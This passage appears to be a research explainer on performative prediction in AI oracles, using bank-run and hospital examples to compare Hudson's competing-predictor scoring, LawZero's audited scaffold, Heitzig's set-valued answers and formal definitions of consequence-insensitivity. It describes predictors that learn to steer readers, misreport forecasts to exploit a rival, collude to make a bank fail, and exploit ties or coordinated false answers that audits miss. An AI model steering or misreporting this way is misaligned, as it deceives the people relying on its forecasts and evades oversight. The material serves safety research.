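The main theorem guarantees strict honesty only about the action that the reader takes. A predictor gains nothing by lying about the other actions, but it may not lose anything either. Hudson points out that a rival can punish a large enough lie by luring the reader into taking the action it was about. To do that here, B would have to forecast a risk just below 0.45 for a warning, which is 27 points too low, and B benefits only if A's forecast is even further from the truth. A could therefore report anything from just above 0.45 to 0.99 for a warning without B being able to exploit it. If the true risk after a warning were 0.50, the same reasoning would confine A's forecast to between 0.45 and 0.55, so the limits are tightest for actions nearly as good as the best one.

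Under Hudson's rule, the reader takes an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. This makes honesty about every action strictly best for the predictors. But slight errors would make them disagree about every action, and the reader's choice would then not depend on her preferences.

A real regulator might also be unwilling to ignore the gloomier of two forecasts. She could average them instead. Averaging works with two predictors if her preferences satisfy independence, a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with more. Suppose five predictors all say that the bank is certain to fail if she stays silent and has a 0.72 risk of failing if she issues a warning. One predictor acting alone can lower the average for silence only to 0.80 and raise the average for a warning only to 0.776. She still issues the warning, so no predictor gains by telling the truth. Hudson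 shows that averaging works for any number of predictors if they can act together, because all but one can jointly correct the lie and gain while the remaining one loses. Believing one predictor chosen at random also works.

### Training with relative scores

Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probability of each outcome given the situation and action. The simulated reader had randomly generated preferences and chose actions by a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher expected utility more likely to be chosen. Hudson trained the predictors on the logarithmic score and deliberately ran the gradient through the reader's choice, so that training rewarded forecasts for changing which action she took.

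The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of relative scoring. The "exact" form scored the model against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts, with a stop-gradient on the copy's forecasts. The other form used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, and trained each against the other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions the reader took. But accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the reader's utility stopped improving. The model had learned to keep her away from actions that were hard to predict. This was self-reinforcing, because a worse forecast for an action increased the model's incentive to prevent her from taking it. Under both forms of relative scoring, accuracy improved both for the actions she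 took and across all eight, and her utility kept rising.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. One treatment was a stop-gradient on the reader's choice. The exact form of relative scoring behaved much like it, because the gradient term for changing the reader's choice is multiplied by the model's lead over its rival, which is zero when the rival is an identical copy. Dropout reduced steering faster than the stop-gradient did and led to higher accuracy and utility for the reader. Its advantage over the stop-gradient was statistically significant, but its advantage over the exact form was not.

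Hudson suggests that small differences between the two models' forecasts help because the more accurate model gains when the reader takes an action whose outcome they forecast differently. That model therefore has an incentive to get her to reconsider actions it had previously deterred her from taking.

The main text plots these results but doesn't state the effect sizes. Hudson found no major changes when using averaged forecasts, the Brier score, more than two predictors or prior training on historical data. The softmax rule gives every action some chance of being chosen, so the main experiments did not test the deterministic choice covered by the main theorem. One check came closer to deterministic choice by restricting the reader to actions with above-median expected utility.

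The experiments use a very simple environment, and a developer who can find the gradient through the reader's choice can block it. Relative scoring would be more useful where there is no such gradient, for example when a predictor searches for its best-scoring answer. The theory covers this case, but the experiments don't test it.

### Rivals that know different things

The theorem's strongest assumption is that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose B misjudges how depositors react to warnings and reports risks of 0.50 for silence and 0.48 for a warning, while A knows that the true risks are 0.45 and 0.72. If A is honest, the regulator says nothing and A beats B by only (0.50 − 0.45)² = 0.0025. If A instead reports 0.90 for silence but still reports 0.72 for a warning, the regulator relies on B's forecasts and issues a warning. A then beats B by (0.72 − 0.48)² = 0.0576. A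 predictor with better information can therefore gain by misreporting a risk to steer the reader towards an action whose outcome its rival predicts badly.

This same incentive seemed to help the dropout model. In that model, neither set of forecasts had a lasting advantage, whereas a rival with a permanent blind spot can be exploited repeatedly. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson reported that giving the predictors different information made no difference in the toy model. But after working on the problem extensively, Hudson thought that a theoretical solution was unlikely to exist without further unrealistic assumptions.

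Using two copies of one model largely avoids unequal information and the cost of training a second model. But if each copy reasons that its twin will report whatever it reports, both expect a score of zero for every possible forecast, so the scores give them no reason to be honest. The counterfactual oracle that reasoned this way had an incentive to return 0.80, whereas these copies have no incentive to prefer any forecast, and their answer depends on whatever else shaped the model. Training avoids this problem as long as it treats the twin's forecast as fixed, as Hudson's did.

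Two predictors that aim only to maximize their own scores cannot both gain by colluding, because their scores add up to zero. But if both also had the goal of making the bank fail, they could agree to report 0.80 and 0.72, as in the second row of the table, without lowering either score. Either could score 0.1225 by breaking the agreement, but this would deter collusion only if that predictor gave more weight to its score than to the bank's failure.

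### Whether the list of actions is complete

Conditional forecasts remove other kinds of influence only if the list of actions is detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not individual dishes. The predictor might get the diner to order something cheap by predicting that they will not enjoy the meal. Similarly, if the action "issue a warning" doesn't specify the wording, the forecast for that action could influence how strongly the regulator words the warning.

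A more detailed list may be enormous, but she can search it without comparing every pair of actions. She splits the list in half, asks what will happen if her final choice comes from each half, and repeats the process with the better half. About 20 comparisons are enough for a million actions. Hudson proves that this preserves the incentives for honesty, even though each answer affects the later questions. A capable predictor can shorten the search further by forecasting her final choice. She then compares that action with all the remaining ones as a group.

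This works for one regulator who reads the forecasts in private. It is much less suited to the newspaper, because thousands of depositors react to a printed forecast and nobody could list every combination of their reactions.

### Randomising the choice or paying for results

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, solves the problem with a single predictor by having the reader choose partly at random. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the score for the chosen action is divided by that chance. If the regulator issues a warning one time in 100, she multiplies the score for a warning by 100. On average, the multiplier offsets the rarity of warnings, so the forecasts for silence and for a warning count equally, and the predictor gains nothing by changing how likely she is to choose either.

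Randomising means that the reader must sometimes take an action she expects to be harmful. Issuing a warning one time in 100 raises the bank's average risk only from 0.45 to 0.4527, but few people would accept even a small chance of a catastrophic action. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that very rare actions require very large amounts of training data. With competing predictors, the reader can limit randomising to actions she is willing to take and still give the predictors a strict incentive to be honest about those actions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomising by asking experts to forecast observable stand-ins for the actions' consequences. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats randomisation, stand-ins and Hudson's relative scores as interchangeable ways to separate an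 adviser's score from the action taken.

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability by estimating it. If a newspaper prints the same forecast p for n similar banks and a share r of them fail, graders can use the penalty

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (p − f(p))², so the best printed forecast is again 0.60, and no rival predictor is needed. This method requires at least two outcomes for each forecast, and it still does not test forecasts for actions that nobody takes.

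A reader could also reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for her. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies how to pay experts for information when the buyer does not know what it costs them to get it. Hudson takes from this work the option of letting the expert choose the action and paying the expert in proportion to the resulting utility. For the regulator, that could mean giving the predictor one point if the bank survives and none if it fails. Silence then earns an average of 0.55 points and a warning 0.28, so the predictor recommends silence.

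This reward alone does not require accurate probabilities, since any forecasts that lead the regulator to stay silent receive the same score. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small accuracy score. The regulator could add up to 0.2 points for accuracy, which is less than the 0.27 points a predictor would lose by causing a warning. She would need to know in advance that the loss was at least that large.

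Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify everything they value, and that an outcome might change what they value or whether they can report it. Rewarding the predictor for results also gives it a stake in the bank's survival. The regulator gets good advice because the predictor picks its answers for their effects, so this method gives up the property that was supposed to make predictors safe.

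## Choosing among several self-consistent answers

A predictor can determine whether a bank survives, even if it isn't rewarded for causing particular outcomes and its forecasts are always correct. This can happen when more than one forecast would be correct once published.

Take a second bank, whose depositors ignore a small risk of failure and panic at a large one. If the newspaper prints p, the bank fails with probability

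- 0.1 if p is at most 0.3,
- 2p − 0.5 if p is between 0.3 and 0.7,
- 0.9 if p is above 0.7.

Three forecasts are self-consistent.

| Printed forecast | True probability of failure | Expected Brier penalty | Failures among 100 such banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 90 |

A predictor that maximised its score would not give an inaccurate forecast for this bank. The response function is flat near 0.1 and 0.9, so changing either forecast slightly does not make the outcome more certain, and every other forecast has a penalty above 0.09. But 0.1 and 0.9 have the same penalty, so whatever breaks the tie determines whether 10 or 90 of every 100 such banks fail.

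### How a tie lets a predictor steer

When two answers have equal scores, even a slight preference is enough to decide between them. A predictor that slightly favored bank failures could act on that preference every time without losing accuracy. With 20 such banks in separate towns, it would have more than a million equally accurate sets of forecasts to choose from. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find every set perfectly calibrated. To notice the steering, the auditor would have to ask what would have happened if the newspaper had printed the other number.

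The scoring rule can also break the tie. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule never gives its best score to a self-consistent forecast that lies between others, so with two outcomes the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest. The Brier score gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected penalty only because they are equally far from one half. If panic raised the second bank's risk to 0.92 instead of 0.9, the expected penalty for forecasting it honestly would fall to about 0.074, and a score-maximising predictor would choose the forecast that causes the panic.

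The exponential rules that force a predictor to be almost exactly honest do not help with this. Their honest-score curve rises from 0 to 1, so they always favour the highest self-consistent probability. The bank's fate would therefore depend on how the newspaper's staff worded the question. Such a rule favours a 0.9 chance of failure if they define the event as "the bank fails", but a 0.9 chance of survival if they define it as "the bank survives".

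### Leaving the choice to training

Training with a stop-gradient removes the reward for choosing one self-consistent forecast over another, but training must still arrive at some forecast. Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training with small steps can settle at a self-consistent forecast if the slope of the response function there is below 1. For the second bank, the slope is 0 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 2 at 0.5, so training can settle at 0.1 or 0.9 but moves away from 0.5.

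Full retraining shows how little it takes to decide the outcome. Each round doubles the distance from 0.5 until the forecast reaches the flat part of the curve:

- from 0.49, the forecasts go 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.18, 0.10;
- from 0.51, they go 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82, 0.90.

An initial difference of two percentage points becomes a difference of 80 points in the risk of failure. Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the newspaper first prints 0.45, which makes the true risk 0.40, and the developers retrain on the results from 100 banks. There is about a 2 per cent chance that more than half of those banks fail, which would move later forecasts towards 0.9.

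Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this arbitrariness to a deliberate choice, which the predictor might optimise for a goal that people don't share. They limit the claim to cases where the only self-consistent forecast is safe, or where one picked at random would probably be safe. The second bank meets neither condition, because it has more than one self-consistent forecast and a starting point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 leads to 0.9 half the time. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a predictor with a stop-gradient might influence outcomes so that it can find a self-consistent answer.

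Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a predictor only where a unique and desirable fixed point exists. Before asking a question, its operators would then need to know how readers respond to the answer. Even a unique answer may be undesirable, as 0.60 is in the opening example of the bank.

### Leaving the choice to audited code

LawZero's design separates the prediction from the choice. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor, Q, to answer questions about what would follow if the system published a given number. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies a consistency constraint:

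q = Q(failure | the bank's situation, do(published forecast = q)).

The "do" means that the question treats the published number as set from outside, which matters because a high forecast is normally also evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Under the "do", publishing 0.9 can change the predictor's estimate of what depositors will do next, but not its estimate of last month's accounts. For the second bank, the predictor returns 0.1 for a published 0.2 and 0.7 for a published 0.6, so neither 0.2 nor 0.6 satisfies the constraint. The numbers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 do satisfy it, and the predictor never has to choose among them.

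For a single probability, the program can try all 101 forecasts with two decimal places. Searching is harder when many forecasts are linked. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites a proof that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete when influence is strong. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one.

Bengio and colleagues require the program to choose from its list by explicit criteria that people have audited. They accept several kinds, including calibration on the fixed training data, the residual (how far a candidate is from satisfying the constraint) and the predicted probability of a specified harm. The first two cannot separate 0.1 from 0.9, because both answers come from the same predictor, with the same past calibration, and both have a residual of zero. The predicted probability of harm does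 differ between them, so if the specified harm is the bank's failure, the program publishes 0.1.

This is steering, which Bengio and colleagues accept provided it happens in code that people can inspect and not inside the predictor. Someone must still decide what counts as harm. Failure is easy to count as harm when a rumour threatens a sound bank, but the choice is less obvious when an insolvent bank would lose more of its depositors' money by staying open.

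The design also includes a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be with no forecast. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the second bank, like the first, has a baseline of 0.45 when no forecast is published.

| Bank | Published forecast | Change in the log-odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.1 | −2.00 |
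| Second | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Second | 0.9 | +2.40 |
| Opening | 0.60 | +0.61 |

With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would block the forecast of 0.9 for the second bank, but it would also block 0.60 for the bank in the opening example, which is the only correct forecast anyone could publish there. Bengio and colleagues say that the comparison assumes withholding is the cautious option, and cases where silence carries its own risk need separate analysis. Silence would soon carry such a risk for a newspaper that withheld only bad news.

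Auditing the criteria does not check the predictions that go into them. Suppose a predictor had the goal of making the second bank fail. It could overstate the risk of failure after every forecast below 0.9, leaving 0.9 as the only solution. The program would publish 0.9, the bank would have a 90 per cent chance of failing, and nobody would test the false answers about lower forecasts. LawZero's safety theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a predictor with errors coordinated in this way.

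### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants to remove the choice among self-consistent answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one number, and a mathematical rule fixed in advance determines which set. A predictor estimates how people would react to different answers, but neither it nor any other program selects among acceptable results.

Let C be a set of probabilities that the newspaper might print, and let r(C) be the true probability of failure after it prints C. When C has one member, r is the old response function: r({p}) = f(p). Heitzig also allows the empty set, ∅, which gives readers no information. For the bank in the opening example, r(∅) is the unpublished baseline, 0.45.

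The obvious requirement is that r(C) should lie in C. Many sets meet it, including the useless answer "between 0 and 1", so it doesn't settle what to report. Heitzig therefore defines an operator that collects the reactions to every part of C, including the empty part:

F(C) = {r(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, meaning that it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from announcing some part of it.

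The operator F preserves order. If C is contained in D, then F(C) is contained in F(D), because every part of C is also a part of D. This holds however erratically readers react. Sets of probabilities form a complete lattice, meaning that any collection of them has a smallest set containing them all (their union) and a largest set contained in them all (their intersection). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an order-preserving operator on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, which here is a strongly self-consistent set contained in every other such set.

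For the proof, call a set C closed under F if F(C) ⊆ C. The whole range from 0 to 1 is closed under F, so at least one such set exists. Let M be the intersection of all such sets.

1. M lies inside each closed set C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this is true of every C, F(M) lies inside M.
2. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is itself closed under F, and M, as the intersection of all such sets, lies inside F(M).
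3. Each of M and F(M) contains the other, so they are equal. Every other fixed point is closed under F and therefore contains M.

Heitzig's oracle reports the set M. Because M is a subset of itself, r(M), the true probability after M is published, belongs to F(M), which equals M. The published set therefore contains the true probability. M cannot be empty, because it contains r(∅), the baseline. If the forecast has no influence, every reaction is the same number, and M contains only that number.

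One can compute M by applying F repeatedly, starting with the empty set. The first step gives the baseline, the second adds the reaction to the baseline, and the sets keep growing. They may approach a limit without ever including it, so Heitzig works with closed sets, which contain their limit points. If r is continuous, the iteration then converges to the least fixed point. Without continuity, the least fixed point still exists, but the iteration may have to continue beyond infinitely many steps.

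### The interval for the opening bank

The least fixed point can be a set of separate numbers, so Heitzig recommends allowing only intervals as answers to simple probability questions. The operator then returns the smallest interval containing the baseline and the reactions to every interval inside C.

The opening bank's response function covers only single forecasts, so the calculation needs an assumption about ranges. Heitzig's is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual members would provoke. Since the bank's f rises with the forecast, the reactions to parts of [l, u] run from f(l) to f(u), and

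F([l, u]) = [min(0.45, 0.36 + 0.4l), max(0.45, 0.36 + 0.4u)].

If the oracle starts from nothing, its first interval contains only 0.45. The lower end stays there, while the upper end rises to 0.54, 0.576, 0.590 and so on towards 0.60. These values are the same as the newspaper's successive corrections, but the oracle calculates them before anyone publishes anything.

The limit, 0.45 to 0.60, is a fixed point, since f(0.45) = 0.54 does not lower the bottom end and f(0.60) = 0.60 does not move the top end. It is also the least fixed point, because any fixed interval must contain the baseline of 0.45, and so must also contain 0.54, 0.576, all the later corrections and their limit. If the program rounds each interval outwards to two decimal places, the upper end goes from 0.45 to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.60, where it stops.

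If the second bank's baseline is 0.45, the same method gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.45, because repeated correction moves the forecast from 0.45 to 0.40, then 0.30, then 0.10. The interval leaves out 0.5 and 0.9. Heitzig defends such omissions by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting would never reach those forecasts.

### What the set-valued answer costs

An interval gives readers less information than a single number. Under the assumption about ranges, the opening bank's true risk after publication lies between 0.54 and 0.60. The interval also includes 0.45 to 0.54 only because its construction covers the case where readers learn nothing. The narrower range would serve a depositor better, but it is not strongly self-consistent.

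Readers may also react to the width of the range. Suppose depositors at the bank in the opening example take any range wider than ten percentage points as a sign that the newspaper is hiding something, and their reaction raises the risk to 0.70. The interval from 0.45 to 0.60 would then be wrong once published. The construction can allow for this by giving 0.45 to 0.70 instead, but only if the predictor knows how people respond to ranges. Heitzig lists estimating reactions to unpublished answers as an open problem.

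Heitzig's worked example is a startup whose founder reacts to the forecast. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. The founder finds ambiguity unsettling, which pulls the outcome towards the baseline. Without the restriction to intervals, the least fixed point consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated points above it. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the baseline lies below the threshold that separates them from 0.1.

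For such cases, Heitzig offers an even-handed alternative, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For both the startup and the second bank, this set is 0.10 to 0.90. That range excludes very little, and the second bank's risk then depends on which part of it the depositors respond to. The risk is 0.1 if they respond to the lower end, 0.5 if they respond to the midpoint, and 0.9 if they respond to the upper end.

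The choice between the least set and the even-handed one therefore has consequences, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. Whoever makes it also decides whether to allow only intervals and what counts as giving no answer. These decisions apply to all questions, so they are much harder to tailor to one bank than case-by-case choices. But the least set depends heavily on the baseline. At a baseline of 0.49 the second bank's interval is 0.10 to 0.49, and at 0.51 it is 0.51 to 0.90. A predictor that misjudged the baseline by two percentage points, or misreported it, could move the answer from below 0.5 to above it, or the reverse, without breaking the rule.

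Heitzig presents the construction as a complement to LawZero's design, where it could replace the audited choice among fixed points with a rule that leaves no discretion. It doesn't fit that design exactly, because LawZero's program publishes one number and Heitzig's publishes a set. In both designs, the predictor learns only to estimate reactions, and no learning signal passes back through the answer that the search selects.

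### When no single forecast is correct

The hospital that gives extra care when a patient's forecast risk is above 70 per cent has no self-consistent forecast, and retraining on only the latest results makes its forecasts alternate between 90 and 20 per cent. Retraining on the whole history instead brings the forecasts ever closer to 70 per cent, because the average of past outcomes rises whenever it is at or below that level and falls whenever it is above. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves more generally that if a learning method's average regret shrinks to zero, a random mixture of the models it produced becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture generated. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. The stability applies only to the average, however, and each patient's risk is still 20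 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it.

In LawZero's design, the program can publish the forecast with approximately the smallest residual. For this hospital that is 70 per cent, which is also the best-scoring forecast, so nobody gets the care. The guardrail would not block it, because mortality would be 90 per cent, the same as with no forecast. Under the harm criterion, the program would instead publish a forecast above the threshold, which gets the patients treated but is much less accurate. The auditors would have to decide in advance which criterion takes priority.

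Heitzig's construction still gives an answer, because the Knaster–Tarski theorem does not require continuity. With no forecast, mortality is 90 per cent. Announcing 90 per cent brings it down to 20, and announcing 20 brings it back to 90. The least set is therefore {0.2, 0.9}, which the iteration reaches in two steps, or the range from 0.2 to 0.9 if the oracle must report an interval. The set and the interval are both true whatever the hospital does next. But the hospital's rule applies to a single number, so its staff must decide how to apply it to a set. If they compare the upper end with the threshold, every patient gets the extra care, and if they compare the lower end, none does.

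## Precise definitions of insensitivity to consequences

In the sense used so far, a predictor has no goals if nothing selects its answers for their effects. This definition is too loose to prove anything about a design or to settle a disputed case. Researchers have proposed several more precise definitions, which lead to different conclusions even about the bank in the opening example.

We can test a definition on three predictors. One returns the unpublished baseline of 0.45, one the self-consistent forecast of 0.60, and one the score-maximising forecast of 0.80. A good definition would exclude the predictor that returns 0.80 and allow the one that returns 0.60, since people want forecasts that are accurate once published.

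| Definition | Returns 0.45 | Returns 0.60 | Returns 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer ignores how readers respond | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| The answer depends on readers' response only through which forecasts are correct | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Training gives no incentive to control the outcome | Allowed | Depends on the training | Excluded |
| The system would not adapt if its answers had different effects | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
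| Consequence-invariance (LawZero) | Allowed | Allowed | Sometimes allowed |

The definitions apply to the process that produces a number, not to the number itself. A program that returned 0.80 for every bank would be useless, but no part of the process would select that answer for its effects.

### Ignoring effects altogether

The strictest definition requires a predictor to give the same answer for every response function. If depositors react half as strongly to the newspaper, the self-consistent forecast falls from 0.60 to about 0.51, while the baseline stays at 0.45. A predictor that returns the self-consistent forecast therefore fails, even though it is honest in both cases, and one that returns the baseline passes.

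This is the "consequence-blindness" that Hudson and Treutlein propose in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Hubinger and colleagues find the idea somewhat nebulous, because a prediction can affect its own truth in many ways other than through the people who read it. For example, another AI might work out in advance what the predictor will return. If the bank's owners used such an AI, they could put in more money before the newspaper came out, even if the forecast were sealed in an envelope.

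The case of the two newspapers with counterfactual oracles raises a similar difficulty. Each oracle's forecast ended up near 0.58 because it took into account depositors' reaction to the other newspaper's forecast. Whether the oracle was insensitive to consequences depends on whether "the response function" covers reactions to a rival's forecast or only reactions to the oracle's own.

### Depending on effects only through the truth

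A looser definition lets the predictor's answer depend on readers' reactions, but only insofar as those reactions determine which forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they would be correct after publication. If two banks have the same set of self-consistent forecasts, the predictor must give the same answer for both.

A second bank, with response function 0.48 + 0.2p, has the same self-consistent forecast as the opening bank, so an honest predictor returns 0.60 for both. A score-maximising predictor fails the definition because the best-scoring forecast is 0.80 for the opening bank but about 0.63 for the second, where a forecast has less power to make the outcome certain. A predictor that returns the baseline passes because it doesn't use the response function, which shows that the definition does not guarantee accuracy.

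The definition does not work when there are several self-consistent forecasts. For the bank whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a predictor that always returned the highest would satisfy the definition, because its choice depends only on the list of self-consistent forecasts. Yet it would cause 90 of every 100 such banks to fail.

A test of intention has the same weakness. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on which an agent intends to influence something if it would not mind acting differently were that effect guaranteed anyway. Suppose the opening bank were guaranteed to fail with probability 0.68, the risk that a printed 0.80 produces. A score-maximising predictor would then do better by returning 0.68, so its effect on the bank was part of its reason for returning 0.80. An honest predictor would still return 0.60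 if a risk of 0.60 were guaranteed. A predictor that chose 0.9 at the other bank in order to make it fail would likewise still return 0.9 if a risk of 0.9 were guaranteed, because any other answer would be less accurate. The test therefore finds no intention to influence the bank.

### No incentive to control the outcome

Another approach is to examine what training rewards rather than the answers a system gives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a diagram whose arrows represent causes. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the system could raise its reward by using its decision to influence that variable.

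Their formal test separates two effects of a decision that normally come together. For the bank, grade the number 0.80, but let depositors react to some other number d. The expected Brier penalty is then

0.64 − 0.6f(d).

This is 0.232 if depositors also see 0.80, 0.184 if they see 1, and 0.424 if they see 0. The predictor's score therefore depends on how its forecast affects the bank, separately from how well the forecast describes it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. Here the chain runs from the forecast through what happens to the bank to the score. Training on old records breaks this chain, as do a counterfactual oracle's rewarded episodes.

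Side effects do not count. A printed 0.45 raises the risk to 0.54, but a predictor trained only on old records gained nothing from that increase. Variables that the predictor would benefit from controlling but can't control don't count either. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for ignoring this limit. Under that definition, a system qualified if it would score better were it able to set a variable however it liked. Even the forecaster with the sealed envelope would qualify, because its expected penalty would fall from 0.2475 to zero if it could make the bank's failure certain.

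The same work separates incentives to control a variable from incentives to respond to one. A forecaster who knows the newspaper's reputation should respond to it, reporting 0.60 if depositors trust the paper and 0.51 if they half trust it. Responding to the reputation gives the forecaster no incentive to change it.

The definition works less well for honest forecasts that take their own effects into account. Boeken and colleagues' corrected penalty has an average of (p − f(p))², so a predictor trained on it does best by returning 0.60. But the diagram still contains the chain of arrows. If graders score a forecast of 0.60 while depositors react to a forecast of 1, the penalty rises from zero to 0.0256. By the formal test, therefore, a training method that rewards only accuracy creates an incentive to control the bank. Training with a stop-gradient also leads to 0.60, but it passes the test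 if the diagram treats the outcome as a constant at each update.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) starts from parts of the world that are "delicate", meaning that they are easy to manipulate and that it is hard to specify what we want for them. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The proposal removes any incentive to control the delicate part and accepts that the system may still affect it by accident. To apply this to the bank, designers could grade each forecast against the outcome that some default forecast would have produced:

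| Default | Best answer |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.45 |
| A printed 0.50 | 0.56 |
| A printed 0.60 | 0.60 |

None of these predictors gains by moving the bank, but only the last gives readers a correct forecast. Its designers had to know the answer before choosing the default. Accidental effects also need to be harmless, a requirement the paper calls stability. The bank with three self-consistent forecasts is not stable, because a forecast that starts slightly above 0.5 ends at 0.9 when the newspaper keeps correcting it.

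Everitt and colleagues say that their diagrams cannot compare the strength of incentives. The chain of arrows looks the same whether a forecast can move the risk by 40 percentage points or by a thousandth of one. Drawing a diagram also requires knowing the causal structure.

### Systems that would not adapt

The causal structure can be hard to get right. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example from Everitt and colleagues in which a system recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for the number of clicks, it may gain by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, which removes the chain of arrows in the diagram that runs through the user's later opinions. They specify that the model must describe the original user.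 But if designers train the model on past users' clicks, as is common, it learns how earlier recommendations changed people. The recommender then adapts to how people are influenced, although the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

The same mistake could happen with a predictor graded against a model of depositors. If that model was trained on data from months when the newspaper printed forecasts, its predictions would include depositors' reactions to those forecasts. According to Kenton and colleagues, such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the decisions do not depend on one another.

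"Discovering Agents" proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right is an agent because it would start going left if someone moved the cheese there and the mouse had a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not change if the pipe got wider.

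Reversing this defines a predictor as insensitive to consequences when it would not change its answers if they affected the world differently. The honest forecaster does not meet this definition, because its answer changes from 0.60 to 0.51 when depositors react half as strongly, as an agent would adapt to a change in the consequences of its actions.

Under Kenton and colleagues' more careful full test, a system's output counts as a decision only if the system stops adapting once that output has no effects. Suppose the model contains only the forecast and the bank's fate. If depositors stop reading the newspaper, the honest forecaster still adapts its forecast to the bank's risk, returning 0.45 for a risk of 0.45 and 0.30 for a risk of 0.30. It wasn't adapting in order to affect the bank, so its forecast doesn't count as a decision.

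But the forecast also affects the forecaster's score. If the model includes the score and the test removes that effect too, training would not adapt the forecast to anything, so the forecast counts as a decision. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a "critic", the part of some reinforcement-learning systems that predicts rewards. They class it as a decision-maker whose goal is accuracy, alongside an "actor" that uses its predictions. They acknowledge that such labels depend on which variables the model includes.

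Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether the experiment includes training. A trained network with frozen parameters cannot learn that the world has changed, so Kenton and colleagues would generally not call it an agent, even if it had learned to return 0.80 during training. They would count the network and its training process together as an agent. Language models complicate this, because someone can tell a model that depositors have stopped trusting the newspaper, and its answer may change without any training.

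The reversed definition is therefore a poor way to identify predictors without goals, because a well-informed predictor should adapt when its influence on the world it forecasts changes. A more revealing experiment varies how strongly readers react while keeping the correct forecast the same, as in the pair of banks whose self-consistent forecast is 0.60. A predictor that changes its answer in this experiment is using its influence for something other than accuracy.

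### LawZero's exchanges of equally probable futures

In LawZero's definition, Bengio and colleagues ask whether a predictor treats futures alike when its starting assumptions give no reason to distinguish them. The definition does not mention the response function or a reward.

The definitions first divide everything the predictor might describe into past and future. The past contains the training records, the choice of which records to collect, the causal laws that might govern the world, and anything that could have helped cause a record. Everything else is future, including every published forecast. In the bank example, last month's accounts and the law describing how depositors react are past, while the number in tomorrow's newspaper and what happens to the bank are future.

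Call a complete description of everything past and future a world. An exchange of futures, written σ, swaps each world with one that has the same past. Every event must also have the same prior probability as the event that replaces it. The prior, P₀, is the probability assigned before the predictor takes account of its training records. If y is the statement that a future fair coin lands heads, one exchange turns y into the statement σy that the coin lands tails.

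A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every exchange,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y when told x. The equation applies whenever the predictor can be asked both questions.

Suppose a draw from 100 equally likely tickets decides the bank's fate, and with no forecast the bank fails on 45 of them. Exchanges can shuffle the tickets in any way, so an invariant predictor must give the bank's failure the same probability as any other set of 45 tickets. If its probabilities also add up properly, it gives each ticket 0.01 and failure 0.45. Without that condition, it could give failure any probability, as long as it gives every set of 45 tickets the same one. Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor that gives the same answer to every question is invariant.

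The honest target of LawZero's training is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, which is the prior updated on the dataset D. They prove that it is invariant. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

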